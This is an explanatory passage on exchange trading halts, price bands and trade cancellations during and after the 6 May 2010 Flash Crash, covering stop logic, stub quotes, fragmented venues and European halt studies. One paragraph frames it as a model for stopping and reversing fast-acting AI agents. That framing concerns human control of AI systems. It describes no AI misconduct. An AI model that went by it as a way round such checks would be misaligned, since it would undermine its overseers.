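# Trading halts, price bands and trade cancellation after the 2010 Flash Crash, and what they suggest for stopping and reversing AI systems

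## What are trading halts, price bands and cancelled trades?

Stock and futures exchanges use trading halts, price bands and trade cancellations to contain abnormal price moves. A halt stops trading temporarily. A price band sets upper and lower limits on the price at which a security may trade at a given moment. In a cancellation, which traders call busting or breaking a trade, the exchange declares an executed trade void. Halts and cancellations existed in the United States before the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when heavily automated markets plunged and recovered within about twenty minutes. One stock opened above $40 that day, traded at a penny and closed above $40 again, according to Schapiro (2010), *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, the Senate testimony of the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets. After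 the crash, regulators and exchanges revised the rules for halts and cancellations and added price bands.

### The order book

A share can sell for a cent because of how an exchange matches buyers with sellers. For each security, the exchange keeps an order book, a list of waiting orders to buy (bids) and to sell (offers) at stated prices. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer is the spread, and the number of shares waiting at a given price is the depth. A market with a narrow spread and plenty of depth is liquid, meaning an investor can trade a fair amount without moving the price much.

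Most investors use one of the order types that SEC staff define in *Understanding Order Types*. A market order is an instruction to buy or sell immediately at the best available price, whatever that is. A limit order sets the worst price the investor will accept, so it may never execute. Suppose the bids for a share are as shown in the table below, and an investor sends a market order to sell 1,000 shares.

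| Bid price | Shares wanted | Shares the order sells | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 300 | 300 | $3,000 |
| $9.95 | 300 | 300 | $2,985 |
| $9.90 | 200 | 200 | $1,980 |
| $0.01 | 1,000 | 200 | $2 |

The exchange's computer fills the order from the top of the list down. After 800 shares, the best remaining bid is one cent, so the last 200 shares sell for $2 in total. The seller, who saw a price of $10.00 on the screen and expected $10,000, receives $7,967. The computer has executed the market order correctly. With a limit of $9.90 on the same order, the seller would have sold 800 shares and kept 200.

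The bid at a cent comes from a market maker, a firm that trades for its own account and registers with an exchange to quote both a buying and a selling price for a security throughout the day. In 2010, exchange rules required both quotes but generally let the firm choose the prices. The rules had once required quotes to be "reasonably related to the prevailing market", but exchanges successfully argued that competition made this requirement unnecessary, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a staff report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator. A market maker that wanted to stop trading could therefore meet its duty to quote by posting a stub quote, which is a quote far from the market price.

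Trades against stub quotes made up a significant share of the extreme trades that exchanges later cancelled, and in November 2010 the SEC (2010) approved rules that effectively banned these quotes. During most of the day, a market maker's new quote for one of the larger stocks must now be within 8 percent of the best price in the market. In the example, its bid would have had to be $9.20 or higher. The ban brings the last bid closer to the market price, but a big enough sell order can still use it up. Some firms that supply bids also have no duty to keep supplying them, including some high-frequency trading firms, which trade by computer at very high speed. Schapiro reported evidence that firms active earlier on 6 May had withdrawn once prices fell quickly.

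Stop-loss orders can make the price fall further when there is a gap in the book. A stop-loss order becomes a market order once the price reaches a level that the investor has chosen. Suppose another investor in the example owns 500 shares and has set a stop at $9.92. The sale at $9.90 triggers the stop when only the stub quote is left, so the 500 shares sell for $5 in total. If there had been other bids below $9.90, the new sale would have pushed the price down through them, perhaps to the next investor's stop. In May 2010, the CFTC and SEC staffs were still investigating whether such chain reactions explained the worst declines in single stocks. An investor can avoid selling at such a low price by using a stop-limit order, which becomes a limit order when triggered, but the shares may then not sell at all.

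### Many venues and linked prices

The example has a single order book, but a real US share trades on many venues at once. A venue is any exchange or other trading system where people can buy and sell a security. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, counted 17 exchanges, more than 30 alternative trading systems and over 200 over-the-counter venues in its *Equities and Options Monthly Metrics* (2026). Cboe, an exchange operator, reports in its *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* that 50.6 percent of US share volume in 2025 traded away from the exchanges. Some of this trading takes place in dark pools, which do not publish their quotes, and some inside brokerage firms that fill their customers' orders themselves.

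In 1975 Congress directed the SEC to help build a national market of competing venues linked by technology, because it believed competition would produce more liquidity than one dominant exchange. The SEC's 2005 rules then barred a venue from executing a trade at a worse price than another venue was displaying, but only if traders could reach the better quote immediately, so slow, manual quotes lost their protection. As a result, according to the CFTC and SEC, the New York Stock Exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1 percent in 2005 to 25.1 percent in 2009.

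Such a rule works only if everyone knows the best price anywhere. The consolidated feed, the official data stream that combines quotes and trades from all US share exchanges, provides that information. It also carries halt messages. The two processors that run the feed calculate and send out each stock's price bands under the LULD ("limit up-limit down") Plan, the exchanges' joint scheme of price bands and pauses for single stocks. The feed is not always the fastest source, since exchanges also sell their own data directly. In an enforcement order, the SEC found that two of the New York Stock Exchange's private feeds had delivered data before the exchange sent it to the processor, usually by milliseconds but occasionally by several seconds.

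The prices of different securities are also linked. An index future is a contract whose value follows a share index. The most important one here is the E-mini S&P 500, which trades on the Chicago exchange CME. An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a fund whose shares trade all day like ordinary stocks, and most ETFs track an index. An investor can therefore buy or sell the large US companies as a group through the future, an ETF or the shares themselves. Traders keep the three prices in line by arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it, or a close equivalent, where it is expensive. If the future implies a value of $980 for a basket of shares that still sells for $1,000, an arbitrageur buys the future, sells the basket and earns about $20 when the prices meet. These trades support the price of the future and push down the prices of the shares.

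This usually helps by keeping prices consistent, but on a bad day it spreads the damage. Schapiro told the Senate that much of the price-setting for the broad stock market happens in futures, and that professional traders who see the future drop will sell the shares because they expect them to follow. She said an order in one stock can "ricochet to other markets" and set off computer trading in other stocks and derivatives within milliseconds. Shares followed futures down on 6 May, but she cautioned that this sequence does not establish what started the fall. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, said in *Crash Cart* that once the shock hit one market, arbitrageurs moved to other venues, "and within minutes there was widespread disruption".

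### From execution to settlement

When the exchange matches the 200 shares with the bid at a cent, the trade is executed, but the firms still owe each other the shares and the money. DTCC, which handles the next steps for the US share market, describes them in *The Lifecycle of a Trade*. In the first stage, called clearing, the exchange sends the details to DTCC's clearinghouse, the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC). The clearinghouse confirms them and steps in between the two firms, so that it will complete the trade if either cannot pay or deliver. Clearing ends with a summary of what each firm owes. In the next stage, settlement, a sister company transfers the shares between the firms' accounts and the firms' banks move the money.

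Between execution and settlement, the clearinghouse also nets trades, which means it reduces each firm's purchases and sales of a security to one figure per settlement day, according to DTCC's *Equity, Corporate & Muni Debt Transaction Processing*. A firm that bought 500 shares from one firm and sold 300 to another receives 200. If an exchange cancels the purchase of 100 of those 500 shares in time, the firm receives 100 instead, and no one has to send anything back.

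There is little time to cancel a trade, however. Since 28 May 2024, most US securities trades have settled one business day after the trade instead of two, according to the SEC's *New "T+1" Settlement Cycle*, so a share sold on Monday changes hands on Tuesday. The deadlines for cancellation fall within that interval. Under the *Clearly Erroneous Rule* of IEX, one of the smaller exchanges, a firm must request a review within 30 minutes of the execution. An officer can also act without a request. *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a rule from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, generally gives the officer 30 minutes after learning of the trade or, in extraordinary circumstances, until trading starts the next day.

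So for a trade at 2:45 p.m. on Monday, a firm's request must arrive by 3:15 p.m., and an officer's last chance to act comes on Tuesday morning, with the trade settling that day. The two-day cycle allowed one more day before settlement. Until settlement, a cancellation only changes a list of debts. After settlement finality, when no one can revoke the transfer any longer, correcting a trade requires a compensating action, a new transfer that offsets the old one without erasing it. Even before settlement, cancelling many trades creates extra work. On the evening of 6 May 2010, the NSCC delayed its end-of-day processing because exchanges had cancelled so many trades, though its members met all their payments on time the next morning.

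### Before, during and after a trade

The three tools act at different times. A price band acts before a trade, by preventing it. If a band ran from $9.50 to $10.50 in the earlier example, the first 800 of the 1,000 shares would sell as before. The consolidated feed would mark the one-cent bid as unexecutable because it is below the band, so the last 200 shares would not sell.

If those 200 shares are still on offer at $9.50, the lower edge of the band, after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute trading pause, which the LULD Plan applies on every venue. The 800 shares already sold stay sold, but the pause gives buyers time to appear before trading resumes, usually through a reopening auction that collects orders and executes them at a single price. A market-wide halt stops trading in all shares and share options after a fall in a broad index, while CME's stop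 logic pauses one futures contract for a matter of seconds.

Without a band or a pause, the sale at a cent goes through, and the only remedy left is to reverse it. An exchange official measures how far the price is from a reference price and may declare the trade clearly erroneous. The seller then gets back the 200 shares, but not the other 800, and the buyer loses its claim to shares worth about $2,000, for which it owed $2.

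Exchanges can substitute one tool for another. In a rule filing reproduced by Justia (2022), the New York Stock Exchange proposed to limit cancellation reviews during its main session because the price bands already gave similar protection. Cancellation can also back up a halt that fails. MIAX (2022), another exchange operator, described a rule that requires an officer to cancel any trade executed between the declaration of a halt and its official end if a technical fault disrupts the halt message.

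### System-level control and action-level review

An exchange can apply a band or a halt without knowing who is trading or why. Both are system-level controls, rules that stop or reverse activity across a whole system without judging each action. The alternative is action-level review, in which a person approves or rejects a single action before it takes effect, such as a broker phoning every client to confirm an order before sending it.

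Nobody could have reviewed every trade in the whole market on 6 May 2010. The CFTC and SEC counted more than 17 million share trades between 2 and 3 p.m., an average of roughly 4,700 a second. At ten seconds per trade, reviewing them as they came would have occupied some 47,000 people. Reviewing in advance would have taken even more people, because they would have had to check orders, and traders withdraw most orders before they execute.

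The line between controls on single actions and system-level controls is not always clear. In 2010 the SEC also adopted rules that require brokers to put risk controls between their customers and the market, for instance to catch erroneous orders or breaches of a credit limit. Software can apply these checks to every order, so they control single actions without involving a person in each. Cancellation can be either kind of control. An official who examines one disputed trade is judging a single action, though too late to prevent it. When exchanges void every trade beyond a set percentage, as they did after the crash, cancellation is a system-level control.

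People who study how to stop AI systems look at this case because software agents that send messages, make purchases or change code can also act faster, and in greater numbers, than people can approve one at a time. Share markets have used automatic stops and formal reversals for years under published rules, and trading records can be used to check how they worked. AI agents generally have no equivalent of the clearinghouse, which leaves a trade open to correction for most of a day before anything changes hands.

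## What happened on 6 May 2010, and what did the five-second pause achieve?

On 6 May 2010 the price of E-mini futures fell faster and faster until CME's stop logic paused trading for five seconds, at 2:45:28 p.m. New York time. The price rose from then on, but many individual shares kept falling after the pause, and some sold for a cent. Showing that the pause caused the futures price to recover is also harder than the timing suggests.

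The main accounts come from the staffs of two US regulators, the CFTC, which oversees futures trading, and the SEC. They issued preliminary findings on 18 May 2010, followed by *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* on 30 September. The economists Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, who had access to the CFTC's trading records, quote the September findings at length in *The Flash Crash* (2017) and add an analysis of who was buying and selling.

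### Thirteen minutes of selling

Share prices were already falling that day because of the Greek debt crisis. By 2 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was down about 1.5 percent, and the E-mini stood at 1,143. By 2:30 the VIX, a measure of expected volatility based on option prices, had risen 22.5 percent since the morning. Staff described the day up to about 2:40 as a significant but not extraordinary down day.

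At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. According to Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, the New York Times identified the company as Waddell & Reed and reported that a sale of this size would usually take more than five hours. This one took about 20 minutes. The company's program was set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

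Such a program sells faster when other people trade more. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) reports that about 74,000 contracts traded in the five minutes from 2:30 and about 248,000 in the five minutes from 2:40. Nine percent of volume would be roughly 6,600 contracts in the first period and 22,300 in the second. Tying sales to volume makes sense if high volume means that many people want to buy and hold. But the 16 accounts that Kirilenko and colleagues classify as high-frequency traders made up almost 29 percent of the day's volume without ever holding more than about 4,000 contracts. They soon resold most of what they bought, and each of those trades added to the volume that the program was following.

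At first there were enough buyers. High-frequency traders and other short-term traders bought some of the contracts, as did investors who wanted to hold them. Arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares against them, which spread the selling to the stock market. Between 2:32 and 2:45 the program sold about 35,000 contracts. In that time, all the sellers who were changing their positions rather than trading in and out, including the program, sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while the corresponding buyers took only about 50,000. Even so, FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* puts those purchases at ten times the level of the same minutes on the three previous days.

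Meanwhile, by 2:45:28 the bids waiting in the E-mini had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the depth at the start of the day. Those bids were worth about $55 million at the prices at that moment, while the fund's program alone still had some 40,000 contracts to sell, worth about $2 billion.

### How stop logic works

Stop logic is a check that CME's matching computer makes before it executes stop orders. In the E-mini in 2010 it worked like this:

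1. A trade took place at a price that would trigger waiting stop orders.
2. The computer checked at what prices those orders would execute, given the bids and offers in the book.
3. If they would push the price outside a set range, 6 points in either direction, the computer held them back and stopped matching orders. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders.
4. After five seconds a reopening auction restarted trading, by the same procedure that opens each trading day.

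Suppose a trade at 1,060 triggers stop orders to sell 400 contracts. The book holds bids for 300 contracts between 1,060 and 1,054, and the next bid is at 1,052. Selling all 400 would lower the price by 8 points, so the computer pauses trading. If the book held bids for 400 contracts above 1,054, the stop orders would execute as usual.

The size of the next price jump therefore triggers stop logic, regardless of how far the price has already fallen. The six-point threshold was only about 0.6 percent of the E-mini's price, or $300 per contract. Yet the E-mini fell more than 80 points that afternoon before stop logic fired, because there had been enough bids to keep each step small.

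CME calls the 6 points the contract's "no-bust range" because it generally does not review trades within that range for cancellation. Stop logic prevents some trades that CME might otherwise have to cancel. CME Group reported that it cancelled no trades in share-index futures from the period of the crash, and that nobody disputed any. Stop logic had already paused trading in the E-mini several times in the years before the crash, including during the financial crisis in the autumn of 2008. In other contracts, the pause could last up to 20 seconds.

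CME's other automatic controls checked each order separately. They rejected any E-mini order for more than 2,000 contracts and any order to sell at a price more than 12 points below the last trade. Neither check would stop a program that divided 75,000 contracts into small orders near the market price.

### Futures recovered while shares kept falling

The timeline below combines the figures of the regulators' staffs with those of CME Group.

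| Time (p.m.) | E-mini futures | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | 1,143 | Dow at 10,712 |
| 2:32 | Fund starts to sell 75,000 contracts | |
| 2:45:28 | Low of 1,056; pause begins | |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes | |
| 2:47:15 | | Procter & Gamble at its low of $39.37 |
| 2:47:54 | | Accenture trades at $0.01 |
| 2:50 | 1,096 | Dow at 10,232 |
| 2:51 | Fund finishes selling | |
| 2:53 | 1,118 | |
| 3:08 | Almost back to the level before the drop | Most shares back at normal prices |
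| Close | 1,122.5 | Dow at 10,520 |

Less than eight minutes after the pause, the E-mini had regained 62 of the 87 points it had lost since 2 p.m. Shares lagged behind. CFTC and SEC staff found that all 30 companies in the Dow reached their lows after the pause began, with Wal-Mart reaching its low one second after the start and Kraft two and a half minutes after.

At their lowest, about 86 percent of US-listed securities were less than 10 percent below their 2:40 price. The other 14 percent fell further, and roughly 200 securities traded at some point almost 100 percent below the previous day's close. Among Dow stocks, Procter & Gamble fell the most, by 36 percent.

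The extreme prices came from nearly empty order books. When stop-loss orders arrived, many of them from small investors, there were hardly any bids except stub quotes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, 3.6 million shares sold at 90 percent or more below their 2:40 prices, for a total of $557,516, or about 16 cents a share. Buyers could also run into stub quotes, and they paid $457 million for about 268,000 shares at prices more than 90 percent above the 2:40 level, an average of $1,700 each. James Angel, a finance professor, told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that one trade in the auction house Sotheby's went through at $100,000 a share.

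Short sales, in which a trader sells borrowed shares, accounted for about 70 percent of executions against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50 and about 90 percent in the next five minutes. Nobody can profit from shorting a share at a cent, because the price cannot fall further, so these were probably orders without a price limit. Sellers were still trading against stub quotes well into the recovery, since the futures had already been rising for more than four minutes by 2:50.

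ETFs were the worst affected, making up about 70 percent of the securities that fell by 60 percent or more, the level beyond which exchanges later cancelled trades. Staff suggested that market makers may have stopped quoting ETFs because they could not hedge them while the underlying shares were moving wildly. Angel also blamed bad market data, because traders who usually buy when prices dip cannot do so if they do not trust the prices on their screens.

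The pause could stop all trading in the E-mini because the contract trades only on CME's platform. Individual stocks trade on many venues, and in 2010 no automatic pause stopped trading in a stock on all of them when its price plunged. For instance, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, but other venues carried on, and the stock reached its low more than a minute later.

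### Why the market-wide halt did not fire

A market-wide halt would have covered every venue, and CME would have stopped its index futures too. Under the rule then in force, the first halt required a 10 percent fall in the Dow. At its low of 9,872.57, the Dow was down 9.2 percent from the previous day's close, about 91 points short of a 10 percent fall.

Even if the Dow had reached the 10 percent trigger at 2:45 p.m., trading would have continued, because the rule gave that trigger no effect after 2:30. Only a 20 percent fall would have stopped trading. The Dow is also a poor detector of trouble in smaller stocks and ETFs, where most of the absurd prices occurred, because it tracks only 30 large companies. Regulators later redesigned the trigger.

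### Did the pause cause the rebound?

Four days after the crash, CME Group said that stop logic had "arguably" drawn in new orders and so brought about the rebound, though it was judging its own product. The regulators' staffs were more careful. A slide that CFTC and SEC (2010) staff presented on 24 May reads "Rebound begins with CME Stop Logic functionality", which gives the order of events but no cause. In September findings reprinted by Mother Jones (2010), staff wrote that selling pressure "was partly alleviated and buy-side interest increased" during the pause, and that prices stabilised when trading resumed.

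There are good reasons to give the pause some credit. Stop logic pauses trading only when stop orders are about to push the price more than 6 points, so it almost certainly prevented another immediate drop of at least that size. With so few bids left, that drop could have triggered further stops. The price then rose even though the big seller was still selling. The fund's program sold its last 40,000 contracts between the pause and 2:51, more than twice as fast as it had sold the first 35,000, so buyers must have come back in force.

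But buyers may have come back because futures were cheap. The E-mini had lost more than 7 percent since 2 p.m. without news that would justify the fall, and a price that low attracts buyers. Stop logic fires when the book is nearly empty and prices are plunging, so it will tend to fire near the bottom of any short-lived crash, and a rebound will often follow whether or not the pause helps. Accenture's shares fell to a cent and recovered without their own five-second pause. The comparison is imperfect, because the recovery in futures probably helped pull shares back up and because Accenture fell much further. It still suggests that a rebound can happen without a pause, though the pause may have made the fall in futures much shallower.

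One event cannot settle what the pause achieved, because nobody can observe the same afternoon without it. A better test would compare many sharp falls with and without a pause. The earlier pauses in 2008 would be a start, but staff reported only that market conditions had looked similar.

The records of the day also contain little detail about the five-second pause. In an October 2010 speech, an SEC official said that staff had generally aggregated share-market data by the minute and might have missed fleeting events within a minute. Data aggregated that way cannot isolate a five-second pause. Kirilenko and colleagues have futures trades to the second, but not the orders that never executed. Traders could only enter and withdraw orders during the pause, so the trade data cannot show who added bids in those five seconds or why.

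### What high-frequency traders did

The records do show how the fastest traders behaved before and after the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues examined more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini from 3 to 6 May. They first identified accounts that bought and sold all day while holding very little, using only their trading on the three days before the crash. They called the 16 busiest of these "High Frequency Traders" and the rest, almost 200 on an average day, "Market Makers". Neither group was obliged to quote prices in the E-mini.

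The economists then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. On the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders tended to buy in the seconds when the price rose and sell when it fell. This pattern did not change during the crash. Market makers normally did the opposite, buying as the price fell, but their behaviour changed on 6 May. Both groups increased their holdings as the price declined, but together they never held more than about 6,000 contracts, while the fund was selling 75,000.

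Shortly before the pause, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had built up, and the price fell significantly further as they sold. Their sales were large relative to the order book, where bids had fallen to about 1,000 contracts. Market makers waited until after the pause began to sell the contracts they had built up.

These results make it unlikely that the crash came from fast traders' programs malfunctioning or suddenly changing strategy. The same trading habits had caused no trouble on Wednesday but were dangerous on Thursday, when the order book was almost empty. It is less clear how much these traders were to blame, and Kirilenko and colleagues changed their wording on this. In a version dated May 2014, they wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others. The abstract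 of the published version says only that the traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. In the published paper, the researchers also decline to draw causal conclusions from the link between holdings and prices, since each affects the other.

### The dispute over causes

In May, staff found no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism, and listed the large seller as one of several lines of inquiry. They noted that this trader and others had made hedges of similar size before. By September, staff had identified the sale as the event that set off the crash, amid high volatility and thinning order books.

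CME Group (2010) objected in a statement the next day. It described the sale as a "bona fide" hedge by an institutional asset manager, pointed to the bad news from Europe, and insisted that its markets had functioned properly and its safeguards had "operated as designed". A further passage, reproduced in *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010), puts the manager's portfolio at $75 billion, so the futures it sold were worth only about 5 percent of the portfolio. In May, CME had suspected that the share exchanges' differing trading rules and safeguards were to blame. CME had an obvious interest in this view because the E-mini is its product, but the extreme prices did occur in shares and not in futures.

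The staff's numbers support their emphasis on the seller, at least for the fall in futures. Without the fund's 35,000 contracts, the other sellers' net sales up to 2:45 would have been roughly 45,000, less than the 50,000 that the corresponding buyers took. This comparison is rough, because if the price had held up, those buyers might have bought less and some of the other sellers might have kept their contracts. The fund also sold even more after 2:45, while the price rose, so any explanation of the crash based on the size of the sale must also explain why so few bids were left at 2:45.

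Other researchers have tried to do so, and Kirilenko and colleagues summarise their work. Easley, Lopez and O'Hara found that the flow of orders looked abnormally risky for market makers hours before the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen argued that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and the largest S&P 500 ETF may have broken down. Accounts differ even on how the fund traded. Nanex, a data vendor, claimed that the fund never sent orders that would execute immediately, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the fund's orders were market orders.

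In April 2015, the US Justice Department and the CFTC charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, with manipulation. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders you intend to cancel before they execute, so that other traders misjudge supply and demand. On 6 May 2010, his program had placed large sell orders in the E-mini and kept moving them just out of buyers' reach. The authorities alleged that this contributed to the imbalance in the order book. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

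His guilty plea established that he had manipulated the market, but not how much of the crash he caused. According to the authorities, he switched the program off at about 2:40, just as the steepest part of the fall began. At most, then, he helped weaken the order book that the fund and everyone else were selling into. His case also shows a limitation of the earlier research, because a study based on completed trades cannot detect spoofing, which consists of orders that never execute.

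## Why does a halt on one exchange not stop the others?

When an exchange halts trading, it stops only its own matching computer. Other venues keep executing orders in the same stock unless a common rule obliges them to stop and they receive a signal to do so. In general, a halt protects only the parts of a system that share a stop signal and an authority that can order the stop. On 6 May 2010, CME's pause covered the whole E-mini market, but the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) could slow only the trading on its own venue, about a quarter of the total in its listed stocks.

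### Where the orders go

Brokers use software called a router to send each order to the venue with the best available price. If that venue slows down, the router tries the next one. Suppose three venues, A, B and C, hold these bids for a share.

| Venue | Bid price | Shares wanted |
|---|---|---|
| A | $40.00 | 600 |
| B | $39.90 | 200 |
| C | $39.80 | 100 |
| B | $39.50 | 100 |
| C | $0.01 | 1,000 |

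A market order to sell 500 shares would normally go to venue A and bring in $20,000. If A has slowed down and the router goes around it, the order takes every real bid on B and C, and the last 100 shares sell for a cent each. The seller receives $15,911, although a buyer on A was willing to pay $40.00 for all 500 shares.

The books on B and C may also get thinner just as these orders arrive. Normally, when the price on B drops below the price on A, an arbitrageur buys on B and resells on A. Buying 100 shares at $39.90 and selling them at $40.00 earns $10. When A is slow, the arbitrageur cannot count on that sale and may have to hold the shares while the price is falling. Many arbitrageurs will bid less or stop bidding. Traders who hedge with futures or ETFs have the same problem if the market they hedge in stops.

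### The NYSE's slow mode

In 2010 the NYSE had a safeguard called liquidity replenishment points (LRPs), which were price levels set for each share. When a share's price reached one, the exchange stopped automatic execution of orders in that share and let people, including the market makers on its floor, add orders before normal trading resumed. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures* describes this as temporarily turning an electronic market into an auction.

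Only the NYSE used liquidity replenishment points (LRPs), as Euromoney's *FX comment* pointed out. Other venues could trade at worse prices than the NYSE was showing because the SEC's 2005 rules did not protect slow quotes. An LRP had slowed trading in Procter & Gamble on the NYSE shortly before the stock reached its low.

In May, the preliminary report of the CFTC and SEC staffs presented both sides of the dispute over LRPs without endorsing either. Critics said LRPs had made the fall worse because orders went to other venues for immediate execution instead of waiting, which left the market with fewer bids overall. Defenders said the slow mode had given buyers time to appear on the NYSE, and that these buyers had absorbed some of the selling. Euromoney, however, quotes SEC chairman Schapiro as saying that "disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges" had exacerbated the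 disruption.

Both accounts can be true, because an LRP could steady the price on the NYSE while sellers elsewhere ran out of bids. Investors' results then depended on whether their orders waited on the NYSE or went to another venue, and someone with a stop-loss order might not have known which would happen. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to follow orders from the moment a share went slow and compare the prices they got with NYSE prices when trading there resumed.

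LRPs can hardly explain the steepest falls, though. Most of these were in ETFs, and almost all ETFs had their main listing on a different exchange, NYSE Arca. LRPs could have affected those funds only indirectly, by disturbing the prices of shares the funds held. They may still plausibly have contributed to the falls in NYSE-listed companies such as Accenture.

The NYSE later retired LRPs to make way for the LULD system, which applies on every venue. According to WatersTechnology, the exchange still believed LRPs had been of real benefit, and it had long used them as a selling point with investors and listed companies.

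### Self-help against NYSE Arca

The other dispute involved NYSE Arca, an all-electronic exchange in the same group as the NYSE. The 2005 rules that protect the best quotes make an exception for faulty exchanges, because otherwise one faulty computer could hold up trading everywhere. If an exchange repeatedly takes more than a second to respond, another exchange may declare "self-help" and is then no longer required to send orders there.

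Two exchanges declared self-help against NYSE Arca in the minutes before 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. They stopped sending it orders, although it stayed open. Some market participants argued that this cut sellers off from the bids on NYSE Arca. The CFTC and SEC staffs considered whether losing access to those bids had hurt ETFs in particular, because NYSE Arca was the main exchange for ETFs.

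The timing is consistent with self-help being the main cause, but the staffs also observed that ETFs tracking bond indices generally escaped severe declines. If losing access to NYSE Arca had been enough to make an ETF collapse, many of these funds should have collapsed too. Self-help may still have mattered where selling was heavy, since losing an exchange's bids does little harm until sellers need them. The September findings, published by the SEC, cover LRPs and self-help in a chapter on "additional factors", after the analysis of trading in shares.

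### A common pause and its costs

Regulators and exchanges dealt with the coordination problem within weeks. Under a pilot that began in June 2010, if a share's price moved 10 percent within five minutes, trading in it paused on all markets for at least five minutes. The exchange that listed the share then reopened trading with an auction. The pilot first covered shares in the S&P 500, and in September it expanded to the larger Russell 1000 index and some ETFs.

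The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011), a panel of academics, former regulators and industry figures, supported the pilot. It wrote that market design had to ensure a continuous supply of bids and offers in a "highly fragmented, highly interconnected trading environment". But it reported that single erroneous trades had triggered several pauses. When venues share a stop signal, one bad trade on any venue can stop trading on all of them. The committee wanted price bands to act first, with a pause only if buyers or sellers did not appear within a short time.

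Even when every venue pauses a share, options and futures on it can keep trading. The committee asked regulators to clarify whether exchanges for options and single-stock futures should stay open for trading in those contracts while the share was at its price limit. An EU study summarises research by Cui and Gozluklu, which found that US single-stock pauses can also raise volume and volatility in stocks that are not paused. Some traders hold offsetting positions in two related shares, so when one is paused they may adjust by trading the other.

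### Does fragmentation make falls worse?

Madhavan (2012), then at the asset manager BlackRock, found in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* that securities whose trading had been more fragmented beforehand tended to fall further on 6 May. He measured fragmentation with a Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each venue's share of the trading in a security. If one venue has all the trading, the index is 1. If four venues have a quarter each, it is 4 × 0.0625, or 0.25. He also calculated a similar index for quotes, based on how often each venue showed the best price.

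This result supports the idea that scattered order books are fragile, but it does not show that slow modes or self-help caused the damage. Fragmented securities may differ in other ways that matter in a crash, such as how many of their bids come from firms that can withdraw at once.

Menkveld and Yueshen report that arbitrage between the E-mini and the largest S&P 500 ETF broke down shortly before the steepest fall. Arbitrage lets a large seller of futures indirectly reach buyers of the ETF and of shares. Without it, the seller has to find buyers in the futures market alone. The breakdown came before CME's pause, so the pause cannot have caused it, and the link between two markets can fail even while both are open.

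Neither study tests what happens on other venues during a formal halt. In an early theoretical model that Subrahmanyam published in 1994, a halt sends traders from the main market to a smaller one, which gains liquidity while the main market loses it. Morris concluded in 1990 that uncoordinated halts would probably do more harm than good, because venues that stayed open would face greater volatility and more demand for immediate trades.

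Clapham, Gomber and Panz (2017, *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?*) studied 2,337 volatility interruptions on the German exchange Deutsche Börse. Each interruption switched a share from continuous trading to an auction while other venues stayed open. Trading on those venues fell significantly during the interruptions, and they found no evidence that volatility spread there. They attributed much of the drop to high-frequency traders, who stopped trading on the smaller venues. They concluded that halts can work without coordination as long as traders turn to the dominant venue in times of stress.

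The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published a broader study, *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020). The study covered 20 venues from April to December 2016 and identified 8,896 halts in a sample of 10,000 financial instruments, counting the same share on two venues as two instruments. It then compared each share's main market with the smaller venues where it also traded.

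When the main market halted, traders on the smaller venues cancelled more than twice as many orders as they entered. The spread between buying and selling prices widened from 40 to 110 basis points, or from 40 cents to €1.10 on a share worth €100. Price fluctuations fell by about 70 percent because most traders were waiting for the main market's auction to set a new price. The researchers call this a "hidden" circuit breaker.

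A halt on a smaller venue had a different effect. While the smaller venue was closed, new orders on the main market increased by 28 percent. Spreads there hardly changed, because the main market already had enough orders to absorb the extra trading. Orders therefore move during a halt mainly when a deeper market is open to them.

The evidence is mixed on whether trading on other venues during a halt still produces useful prices. Gomber and colleagues found in 2012 that price discovery, in which trading brings new information into prices, weakened on a smaller venue until the main market reopened. But Chakrabarty and colleagues, who studied delayed openings on the NYSE from 2002 to 2005, found that trades on other venues added information. Stopping every venue would prevent the bad trades but also lose that information.

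The hidden halt also protects traders unevenly. A professional trader can wait, but a market order already sent to a smaller venue will execute at whatever price is available there. A market with few trades can therefore be dangerous for the few people who still sell. The European figures are medians, so they would barely reflect a handful of extreme trades like those on 6 May 2010.

The difference between Europe and New York probably has two causes. First, traders recognized the halted European exchanges as the main markets and knew an auction would follow, whereas the NYSE handled only about a quarter of the trading in its own listed stocks. Second, many of the orders on 6 May 2010 were automatic stop-loss or other market orders, which do not wait for a better price.

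Guillaumie and colleagues also left the most violent episodes out of their main comparisons. They excluded halts within ten minutes of another halt or near the start or end of the trading day, because they could not measure normal trading before and after them. They had no comparable falls without a halt, so they could not separate the effect of a halt from prices settling by themselves.

### Separate halts in Europe

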